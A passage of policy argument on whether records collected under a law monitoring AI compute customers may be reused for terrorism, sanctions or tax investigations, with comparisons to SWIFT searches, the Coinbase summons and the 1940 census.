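The rule would prevent the kind of search the SWIFT programme was created for, in which investigators look through records for suspects they haven't yet identified. Someone who thinks such searches prevent attacks could reasonably want a separate exception for terrorism, with overseers who can block a search. Sanctions offences are also difficult, because lawmakers who want AI monitoring mainly to keep chips from foreign militaries will see investigating these offences as part of its original purpose. Those lawmakers should say so in the law before collection starts.

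A rule against reuse would limit tax offices less than it seems, because they could still summon a cloud company's ordinary invoices, as they did Coinbase's transaction records. Those invoices exist whether or not anyone monitors AI. The rule should protect the regulator's files and anything the company keeps only because the monitoring law requires it, such as extra identity documents or years of old telemetry. Extending it to ordinary invoices would give cloud customers a privilege that bank customers don't have.

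Such a rule would not protect the student if the government changed it, as Congress changed the census law two years after the 1940 count. Custodians in several institutions might delay the change, and early deletion would limit what officials could find. The safest course for small customers is not to create the records.
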